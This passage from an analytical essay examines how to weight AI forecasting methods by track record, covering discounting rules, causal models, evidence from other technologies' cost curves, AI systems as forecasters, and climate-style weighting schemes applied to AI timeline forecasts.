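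Analysts can instead discount old errors, for example by multiplying the weight of each past question by 0.9 every time a new one resolves. A record of 38 independent questions then carries as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. With the illustrative spread of 0.15 used earlier, the smallest gap in Brier scores that analysts can reliably detect rises from 0.07 to 0.10. Even so, ten questions after a break, about a third of the weight still falls on results from before it. Discounting faster would reduce that share but leave even less information.

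Dropping the old record altogether is often too drastic. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (2007) that keeping some data from before a break can improve forecasts, because it can reduce noise by enough to outweigh the bias. Suppose two methods have 38 independent questions from before a break and five from after it. With the same spread, using all 43 gives a better estimate of the current gap in their Brier scores than using only the last five, unless the break changed that gap by more than about 0.07, which would be a large change between two good methods.

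Climate models that were most accurate in one 20-year period often lost their lead in the next, so analysts may also want a rule that allows the best method to change. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth (1998) developed one in *Tracking the Best Expert*. After each outcome, the analyst updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, then redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the methods. This keeps every method's weight high enough to recover quickly.

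Suppose method A gives 60 percent to the outcome that occurs on each of 20 questions, while method B gives it 40 percent, and then a break reverses their positions. Ordinary Bayesian weights need another 20 questions to return to equality. If the analyst shares out 5 percent of the total weight equally after every question, B overtakes A six questions after the break. This sharing reduces accuracy only slightly before the break, because A still holds about 93 percent of the weight.

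But the rule responds the same way to a break and to bad luck. If A is still the better method and its 60 percent is exactly right, six questions will all go against it only 0.4 percent of the time if they are independent, but 40 percent of the time if one new AI model settles them all. The analyst must also choose how much weight to share out, which means guessing how often breaks occur. AI has had perhaps two since 2024, too few to estimate that rate.

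### Credit for modelling the cause

All these rules need outcomes from the new regime before they can adjust the weights. A method that models the cause of a break in the trend could forecast the change before it happens, even though its earlier record looks the same as that of a simple trend extrapolation. Supporters of such methods can reasonably argue for giving them more weight than their past scores justify.

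The acceleration at Anthropic shows what a causal model can add. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress depends on training computation as well as algorithms. If AI doubles the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, algorithmic progress must therefore more than double, and she uses a range of two to three times. Algorithmic progress depends in turn on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.

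Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates that AI may now multiply researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12. Someone who only extended the capabilities curve would miss the much larger change in research, which is a reason to expect further acceleration.

The break has also tested some causal theories, including the view that a shortage of computation for experiments prevents extra research labour from speeding up progress very much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace without faster growth in computation rules out the strongest version of this view. A shortage could still begin to matter later. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks the evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards "could go either way".

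A model can include the right cause and still forecast poorly. The AI Futures Project's model explicitly includes AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. They considered changing the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about why it had failed.

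An analyst could still give a causal model extra weight by judging how likely the new pace of AI progress is to last. Suppose past scores support a weight of 0.3 for the model if the old pace returns, and the analyst would give it 0.8 if AI keeps speeding up research. If the analyst sees a 60 percent chance that it does, the combined weight is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The 0.8 and the 60 percent are the analyst's opinions, and anyone can attach a plausible cause to a favourite forecast. A causal model should therefore also forecast near-term consequences of its mechanism, such as how much AI speeds up research, so that others can score those forecasts.

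Even those scores can reverse quickly. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI's contribution to software research as behind the pace in AI 2027, mainly because it had revised its estimate of that contribution in early 2025. By November, METR's figures showed the acceleration from AI running five months ahead of the scenario. An analyst relying on the earlier grade would have reduced the scenario's weight shortly before evidence emerged for the feedback loop at its centre.

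## Can a longer record be borrowed from other fields or built faster?

AI's record is short, but other technologies have decades of data, and researchers could also collect outcomes on AI faster than they do now. The data on older technologies is useful for estimating how far wrong an extrapolated trend is likely to be, but less useful for ranking forecasting methods, because the main methods tended to fail together. The fastest-growing new record is of forecasts made by AI systems, but most of these are about subjects other than AI.

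### What other technologies show

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The team fitted each rule to the data from before a given year and measured its errors in predicting later costs.

Two of the rules resemble AI forecasting methods. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Extending the trend in AI's time horizons works the same way, because it predicts from the date alone. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A compute-based model is similar, because it ties progress to effort, measured as computation.

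Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate, even though the hindcasts for Wright's law used actual later production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The results were close because production of almost every technology grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 7 percent a year under either law.

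*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that in the vast majority of cases the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. In the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Knowing which technologies AI resembles would therefore help someone forecasting AI more than knowing which rule is best.

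Human judgement does worse than trend methods in the few comparisons that include it. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A related report for the US Defense Department, which shares an author with that paper, found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) gives the 2013 paper's success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones.

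An analyst could use this evidence to set starting weights. In the earlier example of Bunn's rule, starting trend extrapolation with six rather than five of the ten imaginary wins would raise its weight after the three invented questions from 0.62 to 0.69. Choosing six is still a judgement, because the studies don't show how much of the advantage carries over to AI.

Computing may be unusually predictable. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data. In a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80 percent of those in computing and communications were judged correct, compared with less than half in every other field. But chipmakers used Moore's law as a shared plan, and Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Part of that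 accuracy may have come from companies working to meet the forecast.

### How large an error to expect from an AI trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far an extrapolated trend should miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as following a steady trend plus a random shock each year, with the shocks accumulating. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

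K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term in the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. If K itself comes from a short series, forecasters should allow for still more error.

They checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the data well.

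Fast-improving technologies were also the least predictable. On average, K was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. The last row of the table applies that relation to METR's time horizons.

| | Improvement per year | Typical shock in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 1.1-fold | a factor of 1.2 |
| Transistors | 1.6-fold | a factor of 1.3 |
| Hard disks | 1.8-fold | a factor of 1.4 |
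| DNA sequencing | 2.3-fold | a factor of 2.3 |
| AI time horizons, doubling every seven months | 3.3-fold | a factor of 2.5, if AI fits the pattern |

With six years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.7 for a forecast one year ahead. The seven-month trend implied a horizon of 2.7 hours for February 2026, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, or 4.4 times as long. A miss at least that large should happen about one time in seven even if the underlying trend hasn't changed. This miss alone was therefore weak evidence that the trend had changed, although other measures also pointed to a change.

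The typical error in a five-year forecast is a factor of 16, or about 36 if shocks persist as they did in the other technologies. The trend takes between two and three years to grow by that much. Someone who extrapolates time horizons to 2030 should expect an error of about that size even if nothing unusual happens.

### Does AI belong with transistors and solar panels?

These error estimates depend on AI behaving like the technologies in the data, but AI already improves faster than any of them. Only DNA sequencing comes close, and its series has only 13 yearly observations. If AI's progress is steadier than expected for a technology improving this fast, the actual errors will be smaller than estimated.

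The sample also favours extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

Most measures of AI capability would not have qualified for the database that Nagy and colleagues used. They required at least ten years of data on the same unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a tonne of aluminium. METR's series starts in 2019 and its tasks have changed, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. The price of computation and the amount of computation needed for a fixed level of language-model performance are much more like the technologies in that database. The record of other technologies therefore supports extrapolating the inputs of a compute-based model more than it supports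 extrapolating the arrival of AGI, which has no unit cost to track.

Other technologies also offer no standard correction for AI forecasts that are too slow. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and data-driven models all predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. But Farmer and Lafond found that at their longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. Errors shared by every method evidently occur outside AI too, but their direction varies.

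### Scoring a model on its actual inputs

An analyst can also learn more from an old forecast by judging its parts separately. Climate scientists do this because a projection of warming depends on both a climate model and assumptions about future emissions. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections with the warming that followed and found that 10 were consistent with it. When they compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 were consistent. Some projections had therefore missed mainly because they assumed the wrong emissions.

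The same test could work for a compute-based model. Suppose one forecasts that effective computation (raw computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will grow tenfold in two years, and that each tenfold increase triples AI's time horizon.

| | Effective computation | Time horizon | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10-fold | 3-fold | |
| Outcome A | 100-fold | 9-fold | The forecast of computation |
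| Outcome B | 10-fold | 9-fold | The link from computation to capability |

The forecast is too low by a factor of three in both cases. In outcome A, however, entering the actual amount of computation into the model gives exactly the right horizon. In that case, the analyst should keep the model's link between computation and capability but take the forecast of computation from another source. The analyst can also weight the two parts separately, so a poor guess about spending needn't count against a good theory of capability.

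Biological Anchors is hard to test this way because it forecasts only one level of capability, transformative AI. Entering actual figures for spending and algorithmic progress changes the forecast date, but there is still no earlier milestone to score. For this kind of test, a model would need predictions, made in advance, of what AI can do at several levels of computation.

A deeper problem is that effective computation is partly defined by capability. Climate scientists can estimate forcing from the gases in the air without looking at the temperature, but AI researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how much less computation AI needs to reach a given score. If scores jump while raw computation stays flat, they attribute the jump to better algorithms and effective computation rises to match, so the link between effective computation and capability can never fail. Measuring algorithmic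 progress on one set of tasks and capability on another would make the test more independent.

Using raw computation alone avoids the circularity, but that version has probably already failed because, according to METR, faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Nagy and colleagues could not separate Wright's law from Moore's because they had no technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially. AI may now be such a case, but an acceleration without faster growth in computation fits neither law. A version of Wright's law that counted all research effort, including the work AI now does, could still fit, but companies publish little of the data needed to check.

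To get a date from a model that passes, planners would still need a forecast of how much computation companies will buy. Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated the growth in spending.

### Asking more short questions

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, in which organisers would track accuracy by type of forecaster. They want questions to have standard wording, and they want to include questions about early signs of later capabilities. They cite as a precedent the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters.

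Repeated rounds of forecasting can show which groups learn from their mistakes, which a single round cannot. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a small contest on forecasting benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus's crowd and Steinhardt himself were best calibrated, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still forecast too little progress.

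More questions help only if they aren't all settled by the same events. The table uses the earlier formula for the effective number of questions, with the same illustrative spread in scores of 0.15. It assumes that each year's surprises are independent of the last year's, which is optimistic.

| Questions per year | Correlation within a year | Effective number per year | Years to detect a Brier gap of 0.05 | Years to detect a gap of 0.02 |
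|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 34 | 2 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 48 | 1.5 | 9 |

Asking ten times as many questions saves little time when the correlation is 0.1. Lowering the correlation to 0.02 by choosing more varied questions cuts the wait by nearly three-quarters. An organiser should therefore add questions on chip prices, regulation, revenue and accidents before adding another coding benchmark.

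Some existing forecasts can be scored soon. The LEAP panel forecast the longest time horizon in 2026 and that year's best score on hard programming problems, and both forecasts can be scored once 2026 ends. Its first date for a Millennium Prize problem is in 2027, and the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. A new tournament that opened in January 2027 would get its first results that July and its last in January 2029. Under several of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI would have taken over most AI research by then.

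Sarma and colleagues say that turning a record on short-term questions into weights for long-range forecasts "remains an open problem".

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that issues 1,000 questions every two weeks, or about 26,000 a year. Half combine two other questions. Some of the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates others from data series such as share prices and counts of protests. People get a sample of 200, because hiring experts to answer 1,000 would cost too much. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

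By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a difference at least as large as the observed one, and in the same direction, would occur by chance 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was 14 to 16 percent, so a real gap is more plausible for them.

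Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when individuals worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and research from the original tournament found that teams beat individuals. The institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 forecasts and that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but a round without teamwork would answer only part of the objection.

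Good Judgment's point about copying matters more for setting weights. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. A system that mostly repeats the market has the market's record, and giving weight to both would count the same opinion twice, as happens with near-identical climate models.

Live contests on Metaculus avoid the old baseline, because people and AI systems forecast at the same time. Wilson reports that the ten best AI systems trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

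These contests also give some support to selecting forecasters by skill. A team of all 274 AI systems in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of ten did. The systems varied widely in quality, so including the weak ones hurt the team's accuracy. The four families of AI forecasting method may differ much less.

AI systems improve so fast that their records go out of date. Over the six seasons since 2024 that Wilson lists, the AI teams averaged about 10 points behind the professionals, which badly understates how good they are now. An analyst has to discount the older seasons heavily, and so loses much of the advantage of a long record.

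Testing AI systems on questions that have already resolved would produce a record almost at once, but Metaculus warns that the answers can leak. A system may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may find an article published after the supposed forecast date. Using an older model whose training ended before the outcome removes the first problem, but the record is then for a system that nobody would now choose.

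ForecastBench may eventually help show whether systems that forecast well over a week also forecast well over several years, at least for prices and protests. It collects forecasts of the same data series at eight horizons, from a week to ten years. The three-year forecasts from the first round come due in mid-2027, the five-year ones in 2029 and the ten-year ones in 2034.

This record is least reassuring on AI progress itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, so matching superforecasters on general questions is a poor qualification for forecasting AI, though some experts deny that AI is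 a special case. Scoring the systems only on AI questions would give a more relevant record, but the outcomes would be more correlated.

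## What happens when a weighting scheme is applied to today's AI forecasts?

People who combine AI forecasts have so far set the weights mostly by opinion. A climate-style formula can't yet replace that opinion, because some of its inputs don't exist for AI. In a worked example, the choice of weights matters much less than an error that all the methods share.

### Epoch AI's two sets of weights

Eight Epoch AI staff members set the weights for its 2023 review, rating five explicit models separately from five judgement-based forecasts. They rated each model on its assumptions and method, and each judgement-based forecast on how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled each person's ratings to add up to one, then averaged them.

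| Forecast | What it relies on | Weight | Chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | How long AI research has gone without success | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | How often economies have switched to much faster growth | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | The rate of major discoveries | 0.03 | 8% |
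| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a scanned brain | 0.03 | 25% |
| All five models | | | 27% |
| Samotsvety | A team of forecasters with strong records | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | The site's users | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | Her own revised view | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | His reading of several models | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 0.08 | 40% |
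| All five judgements | | | 57% |

Past accuracy affected these weights only informally, and nobody calculated a score for it. Most of the staff knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and trusted their forecasting. The staff gave whole brain emulation little weight partly because its projections of computation had not come true.

The result depended heavily on who chose the weights. The five models' combined chance for 2050 is about 16 percent with the weights of the person who gave Biological Anchors the least weight (0.14), and about 41 percent with the weights of the person who gave it the most (0.83).

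Epoch AI pooled the two groups with different formulas. It combined the models with a linear pool, which is a weighted average, reasoning that each weight represents the chance that a model's assumptions are right. For the judgements, it converted each probability to odds, took the weighted geometric mean and converted the result back to a probability. The geometric mean gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. For example, equally weighted forecasts of 1 percent and 50 percent combine to 25.5 percent in a linear pool but 9 percent with the geometric mean. Epoch AI preferred the geometric mean for people who had already taken into account all the evidence they knew.

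The models had a pooled median of 2089, and the judgements had one of 2045. Epoch AI didn't combine the two. When Epoch posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out the 44-year gap, noted that the mean of the two dates is 2067, and asked how much weight each type deserved. Pooling the probabilities equally would instead put the median at around 2060, so the result of equal weighting depends on whether the analyst averages the dates or the probabilities.

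Another reader doubted that a linear average made sense, because whole brain emulation is a separate route to advanced AI. If two independent routes have chances of 47 and 25 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 percent, but their average is 36 percent. Someone pointed out in reply that some of the other models already include brain emulation implicitly. A weighted average therefore suits forecasts of the same event by any route, but it understates the total chance when each forecast covers only one route.

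### How the AI Futures Project combined its methods

The AI Futures Project added methods over a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) relied mainly on time horizons, but the team also gave some weight to revenue in their personal views. Leading AI companies then earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which would be most of the world's economic output. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

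By August the project had three formal methods, and the team gave the most weight to programmers' speed-up from AI. They argued that the speed-up required for the milestone is clearer than the required time horizon or revenue. They also expected the speed-up to grow more steadily than time horizons. Time horizons are easier to measure, however, and they track coding ability more directly than revenue does. All of these arguments are about how the methods work, and none refers to which method had forecast best.

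The three methods gave similar dates, so the weights hardly mattered. The authors' final forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still differed widely.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Much of the spread came from the authors' choice of inputs and their adjustments after running the model. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of how actual progress compared with AI 2027. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered flaws and possible shortages of data. He had done the same with the 2025 model, and by August he thought his later date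 looked more accurate than the model's. This informal use of past accuracy looked mistaken by November, when he and his colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed "independently", as he put it. But each author chose the inputs for all three, which also used the same simulation of AI progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

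In November the project used a stricter form of performance-based weighting. It kept its simulation unchanged but gave zero weight to every run that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7 times. When it instead kept only runs with an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later. With so few observations, adding one more can noticeably change the forecast.

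### Weighting researchers against superforecasters

Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters. They base this on a literature review, citing Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, and did not test it themselves. There is some relevant evidence, however. Experts did better than superforecasters on the four published AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament. Todd found that experts also did better over the 18 months to October 2026, and that company leaders were more accurate than either group and only slightly too optimistic.

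Both comparisons come from periods when AI progressed faster than most people expected, which favours forecasters who expected the most progress. They give some reason to put researchers ahead of superforecasters on questions about AI capabilities, but little indication of how far ahead. Sarma and colleagues' conclusion about the size of that gap still holds.

They rate the robustness of evidence instead of assigning weights. They give high ratings to trends in computation, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates, a moderate rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and a low rating to specific dates for AGI. (Scaling laws are the regular improvements from training with more computation and data.) An analyst can't convert these ratings into weights for the four families, because they measure how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not how accurately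 anyone predicted a date.

### Trying the climate scheme on four families

To use the ClimWIP formula, an analyst would need each method's distance from reality (D_i), the distance between each pair of methods (S_ij) and a constant that sets how strongly errors reduce the weight (σ_D).

Climate models all simulate the same variables, such as temperature and rainfall, so scientists can compare their errors directly. But the four families of AI forecasting methods produce different kinds of output, from dates for milestones to benchmark scores. Even forecasts of AGI can refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

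ClimWIP divides each error by the median across methods. This doesn't help when only one family has forecast a quantity, because that family's error is the median and the result is always 1, however good or bad the forecast was.

An organiser could fix this by giving expert panels, traders and modellers the same questions, which might cover next year's time horizons, chip prices and AI companies' revenue. It would be harder to show that a method's errors on these questions indicate how wrong it will be about AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this objection to the November forecasts, arguing that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually think something else will delay it, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that.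 If they are right, a method could forecast AI research almost perfectly and still be wrong by decades about superintelligence. Climate scientists could point to a physical link between past and future sea ice, but AI forecasters disagree about whether their field has an equivalent link.

The distance between methods causes a different problem. A climate model produces maps with thousands of values, so researchers can often tell that models share code because they make the same errors in the same places. A forecast of one milestone is a single number, and two methods may give similar numbers because they share evidence or because both are right.

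Suppose four methods with equally good records forecast the same milestone. An expert survey gives it a 10 percent chance, a prediction market 35 percent, a compute-based model 40 percent and a trend extrapolation 50 percent. S_ij is the gap between two methods' probabilities, and σ_S, the constant that sets how close two forecasts must be to count as copies, is 10 percentage points. The formula raises the survey's weight from 0.25 to 0.37 only because its forecast differs from the others, and the pooled chance falls from 34 to 30 percent.

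Tracing shared evidence would be a better way to find forecasts that duplicate one another. Cotra's forecast for 2026, for example, partly duplicates the extrapolation of METR's trend that she started from. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates after METR's report on Anthropic, including the AI Futures Project, which uses a simulation, and Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Several of the project's simpler extrapolations that month also used Anthropic's own figures. An analyst could group forecasts by their main source of evidence and give each group one share of the weight, split among its forecasts. Forecasters would have to publish what they relied on, and even then the grouping would miss some of the dependence because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives.

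Climate scientists choose σ_D with a perfect-model test, in which they treat one model's output as the real world. The AI Futures Project's simulation could generate an invented past and future for such a test. An analyst could then run a trend extrapolation on the invented past and score it against the invented future. But experts and traders draw on what they know about real laboratories, so showing them charts from a simulated world would mainly test how well they extrapolate from charts.

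A long record of resolved questions could replace the test, with some questions used to set σ_D and the rest to check it. Until AI forecasting has such a record, σ_D remains a matter of opinion. The November filter required a similar judgment about how closely a run must match METR's estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if overall progress at Anthropic was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, so both loose and strict matching are defensible.

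| What the climate scheme needs | What AI forecasting lacks | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the same quantities | A common list of questions | Practical |
| A reason why those errors matter for the target | Agreement on how today's measures relate to AGI | Principle, at least until AGI arrives |
| A measure of copying | Published lists of the evidence behind each forecast | Mostly practical |
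| A way to set σ_D | A simulated world that experts and traders could forecast | Principle, though a long record could substitute |
| More than 20 models | More than four broad families | Principle, because new versions of a family are mostly near-copies |

### What the weights can and cannot change

Suppose an analyst chooses weights that favour the extrapolation, without using the scheme. The table shows the results for the same four forecasts under those weights, equal weights, and weights halfway between the two.

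| | Survey (10%) | Market (35%) | Compute-based model (40%) | Extrapolation (50%) | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 34% |
| Performance-based weights | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Halfway shrinkage | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 37% |

Any other choice of weights between 0 and 1 would also keep the pooled chance between 10 and 50 percent, because every forecast is in that range and the weights add up to one. This is true of both the weighted average and the geometric mean of odds.

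If someone with much better information would give the milestone a 70 percent chance, the closest any weighting can get is 50 percent, by giving all the weight to the extrapolation. Using 34 percent when 40 percent is right worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.004, while using 40 percent when 70 percent is right worsens it by 0.09, more than 20 times as much.

To remove a shared error, an analyst has to correct the forecasts themselves. For company leaders, Todd suggests assuming that what they predict within six months will take six to 18 months, a rule that would have worked well in the past. The AI Futures Project made a similar correction to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

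Researchers and superforecasters need a correction in the other direction, since they expected AI to progress too slowly. Doubling the odds of the pooled 40 percent forecast, for instance, would give 57 percent, which is higher than all four original forecasts. But the size of the correction has to be estimated from the same short and correlated record as the weights. Many forecasters have also already moved their dates earlier, so a correction based on their old errors could now overshoot.

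### Five ways to use the four forecasts

The case for equal weighting is strongest when people dispute the methods' track record or have a stake in it. Nobody can tilt the result by choosing a convenient scoring rule, and evidence from economics suggests that another scheme would need dozens of independent outcomes to do reliably better. Equal weighting therefore suits a committee or an international body that has to publish one figure all its members will accept. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a separate method, though. Adding a second extrapolation at 50 percent would raise the equal average from 34 to 37 percent, the same increase that halfway shrinkage produced.

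Shrinking the weights towards equality limits how much the record affects the result, and the weights can move further from equality as more questions resolve. Shrunken weights are most suited to decisions that an organisation repeats and can reverse, such as a funder's quarterly review of its grants, because small improvements add up and one bad quarter does limited harm. The organisation should fix the amount of shrinkage before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise, it could choose an amount that justifies any answer between 34 and 40 percent in the example.

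An analyst might instead keep equal weights but exclude clear failures, which can be visible even in a short record. Biological Anchors' assumption about algorithmic progress is already far from the measurements, so an analyst can replace that number without deciding whether compute-based models are better than surveys. Such a replacement is useful for decisions that depend on one component of a forecast, such as how much electricity to plan for data centres. Excluding a whole family of methods needs much stronger evidence. Without the survey, the equal average in the example rises from 34 to 42 percent, a bigger change than the performance-based weights made.

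Weighting by question type allows for forecasters being good at different things, as the 2022 tournament's results on AI and climate technology showed. Suppose the weights in the table suit questions about benchmark scores, and the reverse order suits questions about how many businesses adopt AI. The same four probabilities would then give 40 percent for a benchmark question and 27.5 percent for an adoption question. This approach suits near-term decisions that depend on questions much like those already resolved, such as when a company's security team should expect AI to master a particular kind of attack. However, it leaves an even shorter record for each type, since dividing the tournament's 38 resolved questions among four types would give fewer than ten each on average.

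Finally, an analyst can report the range instead of pooling the forecasts. A single average of 34 percent would hide the fact that the milestone is unlikely according to one method and as likely as not according to another. Sarma and colleagues favour a similar approach. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios, to prepare for those that are plausible and would matter most, and to agree in advance on what would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

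A range is most useful for a single large decision in which one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if the milestone arrives, so it is worth taking if the chance is above 20 percent. Three of the four methods put the chance well above that, and all three weightings support taking the precaution, so the planner doesn't need to choose between the weightings. If the precaution cost $3.8 million, the threshold would be 38 percent and the decision would depend on the weighting. But the choice would then matter less, because the precaution would gain $0.2 million on average if the chance is 40 percent and lose $0.4 million if it is 34 percent.
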